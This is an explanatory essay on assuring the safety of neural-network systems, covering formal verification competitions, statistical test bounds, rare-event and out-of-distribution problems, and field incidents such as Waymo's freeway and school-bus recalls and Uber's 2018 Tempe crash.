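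Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for a narrower operating domain. Under their assumptions, the rounded system always prevents a collision if the aircraft using it flies at about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It doesn't apply to the original networks, but a developer could make it relevant by building the rounding step into the product. The system would then behave like a large lookup table and give slightly less precise advice. Because the method runs the network without analysing its layers, it works for a network of any size if there are few inputs, but a camera produces far too many.

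These networks were an early prototype, so the collisions reveal little about the safety of later versions of ACAS Xu. But they show that proofs about individual decisions cannot replace an analysis of the flight. Researchers now compare tools for the two problems in separate competitions. Sasaki and colleagues' report on the 2026 closed-loop competition, ARCH-COMP, describes it as complementary to the main competition for neural network verifiers, which concentrates on single decisions.

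### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main competition for neural network verification tools is VNN-COMP. In 2025, its regular track had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves it by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it.

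The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 94%. It combines sloping-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition, with slight camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
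| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for small colour photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Reluplex took more than four days on the first property alone. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. A developer who retrained the networks could therefore recheck the whole list within six hours.

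The 94% applies to the queries the verifiers were tested on, not to all the properties an engineer might care about. Almost a third of those queries came from the tiny sentence classifiers. People also chose the problems with current tools in mind, and for some sets they removed the easy ones.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The tool solved every query about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those about transformers nearly two thousand times smaller. If the permitted changes to an image are small enough, most ReLUs in a large network stay on or stay off, so the verifier has few cases to check. Transformers multiply intermediate results together, and straight lines bound products less tightly.

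Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One set of problems used networks trained this way on small photographs. One network classified 84% of the original photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66% stayed correct under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

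### Can we trust the verifier?

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect because the verdict was wrong or a claimed counterexample was missing or invalid. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955. Agate's developer partly blames a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

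Some false proofs may also have gone unnoticed. The organisers can show that a tool's reported proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, although it finished tenth overall and the winner managed only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the designers of this set had already removed most cases in which a counterexample was easy to find, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

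A better safeguard is to make the verifier write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. In the tiny network, suppose that a ≥ b and someone claims that y can reach 1.1. The verifier can refute this by listing two known facts, a ≤ 1 and −b ≤ 0. The checker adds them to get a − b ≤ 1, which contradicts the claim. Proofs for larger networks contain many more such steps, but each is still simple arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for a verifier called Marabou. VNN-COMP's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool, which would let a regulator rely on the checker without trusting the verifier.

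### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as limits on five numbers, but nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues explain that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, while a camera supplies only pixels. If someone had a precise test for which images contain a pedestrian, the car could use that test instead of the network.

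Researchers therefore usually prove only that changing each pixel of one image by less than a small limit cannot change the network's answer. This rules out adversarial examples close to that image, but it does not cover the next image from the same camera. If a pedestrian in a dark coat stands against a pale wall and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, pixels along the edge of the coat might jump from 0.1 to 0.8 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). That change is nearly 180 times 1/255, a typical limit for these proofs.

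The indoor recognition networks in the table show how narrow the guarantees can be. Their properties cover real camera movements, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A robot moving at walking pace would leave that range in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

VNN-COMP 2026 also included an object detector, which is closer to what SMIRK uses. Tools had to check whether at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the same object after small changes to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 queries. The images had 52 by 52 pixels, less than a hundredth as many as SMIRK's, and the designers had replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network.

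One way around the problem is to describe the images with a second network that generates them. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers joined an image generator to the steering network. The combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then prove how the aircraft steers across a range of positions, and nine tools solved all 60 queries of this kind. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from those numbers, but it does not cover a wet taxiway or a low sun if the generator never produces them.

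### Proving the parts around the network

The most promising response is to test the perception network and prove properties only of the simpler components that use its output. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for each component that lists the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees that hold when those assumptions are met.

Suppose a car travels at up to 70 km/h, takes 0.3 seconds to respond, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At top speed it travels 5.8 metres before the brakes act and another 27 metres while stopping, or 32.8 metres in total. Suppose also that its detector's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres. If the car brakes whenever the reported distance is 35 metres or less, it will always stop before reaching a stationary pedestrian it approaches from further away. This argument covers every speed up to 70 km/h and every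 distance error of up to 2 metres.

Testers still have to estimate how often the detector breaks the contract, either by missing the pedestrian or by misjudging the distance by more than 2 metres. They can use the same statistical methods as for any other failure. If the other assumptions hold, the car can hit such a pedestrian only when the detector breaks the contract, so a bound on how often that happens is also a bound on the rate of these collisions.

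A similar approach can correct the errors introduced by compressing the ACAS X tables. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) notes that neural networks alone lose some of the original information, and describes a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the stored advice correct. This is possible because the table is finite, so developers can compare the networks with every entry. But matching the table does not prove that the table's advice always prevents a collision.

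### A proof describes a model of the machine

Suppose the road is wet and the car in the braking example slows by only 5 metres per second every second. It would hit the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. The proof's reasoning would still be correct, but its assumption about how quickly the car slows would be false.

Sometimes the model of the physics is learned too. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, tools check whether a neural network keeps a simplified drone stable, and two of them solved all 80 queries. To make the problem easier for verifiers, the benchmark's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore cover only the controller's effect on that imitation, and applying them to a real drone requires a limit on how far the imitation differs from actual flight.

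Arithmetic causes a subtler mismatch, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the chip in the machine rounds. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on the accumulated error do not guarantee a correct result. In earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules removed that contradiction, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to a limit can still depend on the software and chip that run the network.

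Engineers can reduce this problem by proving a slightly stricter property than they need, as long as the extra margin exceeds any possible rounding error. They can also verify the program that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs in C, ranging from the functions of single neurons to complete networks. Each has a known correct verdict, so developers can check whether a verifier handles rounded arithmetic properly.

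### Has AI made proof more practical?

AI has made verifiers much faster to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak (who found the ACAS Xu collisions) built vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 of the regular queries, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. α,β-CROWN, by contrast, builds on research papers going back to 2018.

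So far this has not greatly extended what can be proved. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and it did poorly on the same kinds of problem as the winner, solving 111 of the 200 queries about vision transformers. General proof assistants such as Lean, in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check, cannot readily replace specialised verifiers. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a neural network in a proof assistant may crash the software, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. Engineers therefore still need a specialised verifier for the network, even if AI writes the rest of the proof.

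AI could also help with specifications. Zheng and colleagues suggest using large models to extract requirements from documents, draft contracts between components and point out missing assumptions, but they insist on independent checks of everything the models produce. Some checks can be automatic, such as testing whether two requirements contradict each other. But deciding whether a requirement is right still takes someone who understands the machine. For example, a perfect verifier would also have found that 35 ACAS Xu networks sometimes rank "clear of conflict" last, and engineers would still have had to decide whether that was dangerous.

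## What do test results say about situations the tests did not contain?

Almost every image a car's camera records in use is new, in that no test contained exactly those pixels. Test results can still bound how often the car errs on new images, provided those images come from the same source as the test images. Bounding the error rate becomes harder when the source changes, or when it is so varied that rare events keep occurring that the test did not include.

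### When use resembles testing

Suppose a developer tests a frozen network on n examples and it fails on a share p̂ of them. If p is its true failure probability on examples from that source, then for any margin ε

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for networks of any size and examples from any source, as long as the examples are independent and nobody used them to train or choose the network.

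Pai applies it to the aircraft system that warns crews about "No Entry" signs. The system takes twelve images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. If misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images before the system misses more than two signs in 10,000. Pai sets the limit in testing at 10% and allows a margin of 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%. For a 99.9% chance that the test result falls within that margin, the developer needs 26,393 independent images. A margin one-tenth as large would require a hundred times as many.

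Successive video frames are not independent, as SMIRK's clustered misses showed. In the extreme case, the network misses either all twelve images of a sign or none, so missing 10% of images means missing 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai therefore uses independence only to set the requirements, and says that developers must verify the requirements on realistic, correlated data.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the overall failure rate, to which rare situations contribute only in proportion to how often they occur. If snow half covers the sign in one image in 10,000, the test will contain two or three such images, or perhaps none. The network could fail on all of them, in the test and in use, and the overall failure rate would hardly change.

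Conformal prediction attaches a range to each individual answer. Suppose a car's network estimates the distance to pedestrians, and the developer compares 999 estimates with measured distances. Sorted from smallest to largest, the 990th error is 1.6 metres. In use, the car assumes that each pedestrian is within 1.6 metres of the estimated distance. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than 1.6 metres. In general,

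P(the range contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

where the developer chooses α, the permitted share of errors. A smaller α takes more data, and 99.9999% takes at least 999,999 measured cases. Even a 99.9% guarantee for every ten seconds of driving would allow a failure about every 2.8 hours.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) warn in *Blind-Spot Mass* that the errors may concentrate in situations with little data. If heavy rain is rare, a 99% guarantee can hold overall even though the range contains the true distance only 75% of the time in heavy rain.

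Both guarantees hold only if the test cases and the cases in use come from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which shuffling the old and new cases together does not change their joint probability.

### When the source changes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what remains of such a guarantee when testing and use differ. For a network that answers yes or no, they proved that

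error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ

The term ½d measures how different the two settings are. Two networks of the same design may disagree with each other more often in one setting than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all possible pairs. The last term, λ, is the error in testing plus the error in use of the single network for which that sum is lowest.

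The bound comes from adding up error and disagreement rates. In use, the network can err only where the best joint network errs or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in use than in testing, and in testing they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose a detector errs on 1% of daytime test images and the developer wants to use it at dusk. If ½d is 10 percentage points, and the best joint network errs on 1% of images by day and 2% at dusk, the detector's error at dusk is at most 1 + 10 + 3 = 14%. The actual error may be far lower, because the bound allows for the worst case.

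Before release, the developer knows only the test error. Estimating the distance d requires images from the new setting, but they can be unlabelled. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The better the classifier does, the further apart the sets are. Estimating λ requires labelled images from both settings. A developer who has labelled images from dusk can test the detector on them directly, which adds dusk to the tests.

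Assumptions can sometimes replace the data. If people can spot the pedestrians in dusk images as well as in daytime ones, the images contain enough information, and a small λ is plausible. A small d is much harder to assume. The ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds disagreed 35 percentage points more often on photographs in unusual settings than on ordinary ones. These networks choose among many categories, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the equivalent of ½d would be at least 0.35.

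Estimating d from samples also requires an extra allowance, which grows with the flexibility of the network's design. With SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters as a rough measure of flexibility, reducing this allowance to 10 percentage points would take about 670 billion images from each setting. The theorem shows what a claim about new conditions depends on, but it will rarely give developers of large networks a usable number.

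Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) ask what is the smallest change in conditions that would push a system's performance past a permitted limit. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.1% otherwise, and the limit is 0.5% overall. The detector stays within the limit until heavy rain makes up 8.2% of encounters. If the current share is 2%, the developer can judge whether a fourfold increase is likely where the car will drive. This calculation covers only changes in the mix of conditions that the tests contained, so it does not cover hail if nobody tested in hail.

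### How often will something new turn up?

Developers can estimate how much they have missed without knowing what it is. Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 events and engineers sort them into types, such as "cyclist crosses from the left". If 120 types occur exactly once, the Good-Turing rule puts the chance that the next event is of an unseen type at about

120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

To see why, we can remove each of the 10,000 events from the log in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. For exactly 120 events, it does not. If we treat each removed event as the next arrival, 1.2% of arrivals are of a new type.

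According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes. German operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse some of them. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next sequence would be one they had already used.

The estimate has almost no bias, but it can be too high or too low for any particular log. McAllester and Schapire's confidence bound gives an upper limit of about 10% for this example, at 95% confidence. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) showed that the estimator's worst-case risk is at most 0.6179/n. If this risk is read as a mean squared error, it implies a typical error below 0.8 percentage points and lowers the 95% limit to about 5%.

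Software testers use the same rule. *STADS* (2018) treats automated testing as a search for new species, in which each test input belongs to one or more species of program behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, since that input would have to belong to a new species. For 10,000 tests with 120 species that occur once, the bound is 1.2%. The 3/n rule gives 0.03% for the same failure-free tests. Good-Turing is therefore a poor way to bound failures, but unlike the 3/n rule, it measures how much variety the tests have yet to reach.

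The 1.2% figure measures how often unseen types of event occur, not how dangerous they are. They might be oddly painted vans, or they might include a child on a sledge. The unseen types add about one crash per 830,000 events if one in 10,000 of them causes a crash, but one per 8,300 if one in a hundred does. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by the harm it could cause, but somebody then has to assign weights to situations nobody has seen.

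The answer also depends on how finely the engineers divide events into types. Almost no pedestrian crossing is new if all crossings count as one type, but almost every crossing is new if the type also specifies clothing, weather and the colour of the nearest car. Pal and colleagues applied a related measure to 1,533 five-second recordings of two people wearing motion sensors. Dividing the recordings by activity alone gave 14 types, and adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement gave 78. When they divided the sensor data still more finely, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples.

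They found about the same figure for 275 hospital admissions and take the agreement as evidence that the problem is general. But if a few hundred or a few thousand records are divided finely enough, the figure will be high for almost any subject. The measure is more useful for comparing two logs that engineers have sorted by the same rules, or for checking whether further driving still finds as many new types as before.

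### The heavy tail of rare events

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that new events may be too varied for testing to cover them all. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that simply driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it might not be enough if there is a "heavy tail" of surprises.

The table compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a surprise every 100,000 miles on average, and its developers drive 10 million miles and permanently fix every kind of surprise they meet.

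| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Share that are one of a kind | almost none | almost all |
| Fall in the rate of unfixed surprises | 99.995% | 0.1% |

In the first world the developers have nearly finished, while in the second they have fixed about 100 problems and the car is hardly any safer. Both worlds had the same surprise rate when the developers started, but the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is near zero in the first world and near 100% in the second.

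Larger test programmes have the same problem with rarer events. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving. If events arrive independently, the recordings will lack about 37% of the kinds of event that each occur on average once per 100 million miles. Each missing kind is rare, but if there were 1,000 such kinds in total, the car would meet one of the missing ones about every 270,000 miles.

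Many of these surprises involve only familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but may not contain them in this combination.

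According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the car standard ISO 21448 requires a sufficiently small likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour, and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reads the standard as requiring statistical testing for the unknown part. The 3/n rule then applies again, which covers both known and unknown causes but requires enormous mileages.

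The argument describes the effects of a heavy tail but does not establish how heavy the tail of dangerous events is. A new kind of event need not cause a failure. For example, a car that stops for any large object in its path can handle its first sofa without a category for sofas. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that surprises have not prevented a large improvement in safety, although its cars can call on human helpers. Koopman expects that catching enough rare events will take at least another decade, if it is possible at all. He also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake without an equipment fault must involve one. This makes edge cases the cause of nearly all failures by definition, so checking his view of the tail requires data on how often new kinds of failure appear.

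### Can a machine recognise unfamiliar input?

A machine that detects an unfamiliar situation can slow down or signal for help, even if nobody predicted that situation. SMIRK's second network detects unfamiliar inputs. The simplest detectors treat a low confidence score from the main network as a warning. Others measure how far an input is from the training examples by comparing the features that the network computes in its inner layers.

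The developer has to choose a threshold, which is difficult because unfamiliar inputs are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 120 of 10,000 events are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. It raises 608 alarms, of which 494 are false, and misses 6 unfamiliar events. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 6 but raise more false alarms. SMIRK's second network involved a similar trade-off, since it rejected most of the false detections but also some real pedestrians.

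Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has theoretical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings the task is not learnable, meaning that no algorithm can be sure of approaching the best possible detector, however much data it trains on. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they do not show what unfamiliar ones will look like. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also overlap. If a parked van hides the foot of a stop sign's pole, a fixed sign and a hand-held one may produce the same image, and no detector can separate them.

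Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which lets the amount of training data needed depend on the problem instead of requiring one amount to be enough for every problem of a given type. That is encouraging for developers, but an assessor who does not know which problem the machine faces cannot say how much data is enough.

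Researchers disagree about how well detectors of unfamiliar inputs work. Garov and Chaudhuri say detection works reasonably well in practice. Koopman, writing about robotaxis in 2026, considers the problem far from solved because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not trained for. The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues note that many benchmarks take their unfamiliar inputs from a separate, specially assembled collection. Telling a street from a plate of food is much easier than noticing that a street scene is rare. A detector's measured success rate also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input its testers chose, so it has the same weakness as the test results the detector is meant to supplement.

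### Does an operating domain solve the problem?

One reply is that no machine has to work everywhere. A developer can restrict a car to certain streets, speeds and weather, and collect test data that represent those conditions. If the car is not allowed to drive in snow, the tests do not need to include it. If the domain is narrow enough, the test conditions nearly match the conditions of use, and the guarantees that depend on this match apply again.

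However, a domain is usually a list of permitted conditions, and the failure rate also depends on how often each occurs. Pai therefore considers carefully describing those frequencies a key part of defining the domain. A permitted condition can also be missing from the data. Koopman imagines a car trained on dry roads and wet roads but never on damp ones, which may treat a damp road as dry or wet. Restricting the domain also does not keep strange objects out. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) warns that automated vehicles must cope with unknown conditions even in simple environments.

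The machine must also recognise when it has left the domain. In a car with driver assistance, the driver sees fog and takes over. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a car without a driver has to enforce its own limits. When something unforeseen happens, it is difficult to detect that the car has left its domain, and Koopman and Wagner list this difficulty among the fundamental sources of uncertainty about self-driving cars.

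Some limits of the domain are harder to check than others. A few lines of ordinary code can check that each of ACAS Xu's five inputs is within range. A car can check its location against a map, and its speed and the time of day against fixed limits. But it has to rely on its cameras and learned perception to recognise roadworks or a police officer directing traffic, and those may be what is failing. Developers can reduce this problem by defining the domain, as far as possible, by limits that a simple, separate sensor can measure.

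The remaining risk is that a car leaves its domain without detecting it. If a car leaves its domain once every 1,000 hours and fails to detect this one time in twenty, an undetected exit happens once every 20,000 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that run day and night, that is more than once a day. Testers can measure how often the car fails to detect fog or heavy rain by exposing it to them, but they can't test a way of leaving the domain that nobody has thought of.

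Once the machine detects that it is outside its domain, it needs something safe to do. A car can often pull over, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Robotaxis call remote assistants, whom Koopman regards as essential to safety. An assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and a car travelling at 25 mph covers more than 100 metres in ten seconds, so the car has to request help early or be able to wait safely. The robotaxi company also needs enough assistants for peak demand. A power cut that switches off a city's traffic lights could cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

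## What have tested machines done in service that nobody expected?

On three days in April and May 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed construction zones on American freeways 13 times. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company's cars had already driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides on them in November 2025.

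### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's defect report to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes its cars driving into construction zones. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributes the May incidents to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

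The 13 entries are not independent failures, because the robotaxis share software and one closure that it misreads can cause the same failure in every vehicle that reaches it. Statistically, the incidents are closer to three events, grouped by day, than to 13.

Waymo started installing new software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

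The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's next filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report that gives 3,871, probably the June figure carried over. The June recall included only fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver, while the November one also includes the sixth generation.

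The accounts also give different dates. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November and another encountered highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 a day later. The patrol vehicles were running a traffic break, holding back all the traffic behind them, and the Waymo tried to get past. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both incidents "last week", which fits the filing's date of 9 November for the three cars but is too late for the traffic break.

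Either two groups of three cars entered closed lanes within a week, or there was only one group and someone misdated it. This matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). If the only group entered on 5 November, it provides no evidence about whether the update worked. The filing is probably right that three cars entered on 9 November, because Waymo has the cars' records and would gain nothing by dating a failure after its own repair.

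The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin but continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

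Waymo replied that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and described its recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. It also cited its low overall crash rate, but its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if the 11 were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 24% of such entries end in a collision.

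By the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy for its driverless cars entering closed freeway lanes. For now, it keeps the cars off freeways altogether. This exclusion bound prevents the problem, but it also removes a service that the cars had passed their tests to provide.

### School buses and a software regression

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation.

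The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. While a car waited for a school bus, the new software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car move off to clear the road. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

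That makes it a regression, but the old version may not always have behaved correctly around school buses either. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an *increased* rate of illegal passes, which implies that there had been some before.

Waymo's tests may well have included a stopped school bus, since any list of American traffic scenarios should have one. But the car would have passed a test that ended once it stopped. To catch this fault, the test also had to keep the bus in place long enough for the car to start moving again, with traffic arranged so that the new software wrongly predicted what another road user would do. Engineers who tested the predictor alone might have found it more accurate on average than its predecessor and still missed the error, which became dangerous only in combination with the older feature.

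Field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, about a week after Waymo had deployed the release widely. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a repair outside its normal release schedule and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said the repair was sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts there, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

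Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin had documented 23 illegal passes by late January 2026, including some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 in Austin, probably an earlier count, and six in Atlanta. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair.

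The repair may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the repair covers about nine months of school. If the cars passed 12 buses a month before the repair and 3 a month afterwards, there would be 24 incidents before it and 27 after, so most would follow the repair even though it cut the monthly number by three-quarters. Waymo's fleet also grew during 2026, so the cars met more buses. Without the number of encounters, nobody can calculate how far the failure rate fell.

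One incident after the repair had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children, then queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

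Waymo's repair changed how the software ranked waiting for a bus against clearing the way, so it could not prevent a wrong answer from a human assistant. To test the whole system, Waymo would also have to test its assistants with the same camera views and time pressure as in service. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some illegal passes, including the first known case, do not lead to a citation.

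### A car that saw the flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

Waymo does not say why the speed of the road mattered. The software may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped in a fast lane, compared with the risk of losing control in the water. The car had already detected the flood, so better detection would not have solved the problem.

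Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain the same day, changing their maps and adding weather-related controls to keep them away from fast roads where and when flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in mid-May Waymo was still developing a final remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The restriction protects the cars only where Waymo can predict a flood, so a burst water main on a dry day could still recreate the original situation.

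### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The earlier accidents at Uber and Cruise had much worse consequences. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash happened before the car's release, during supervised trials with an operator on board.

According to the NTSB's 2019 accident report, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing.

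The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency brake and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator had been looking down and saw Herzberg too late.
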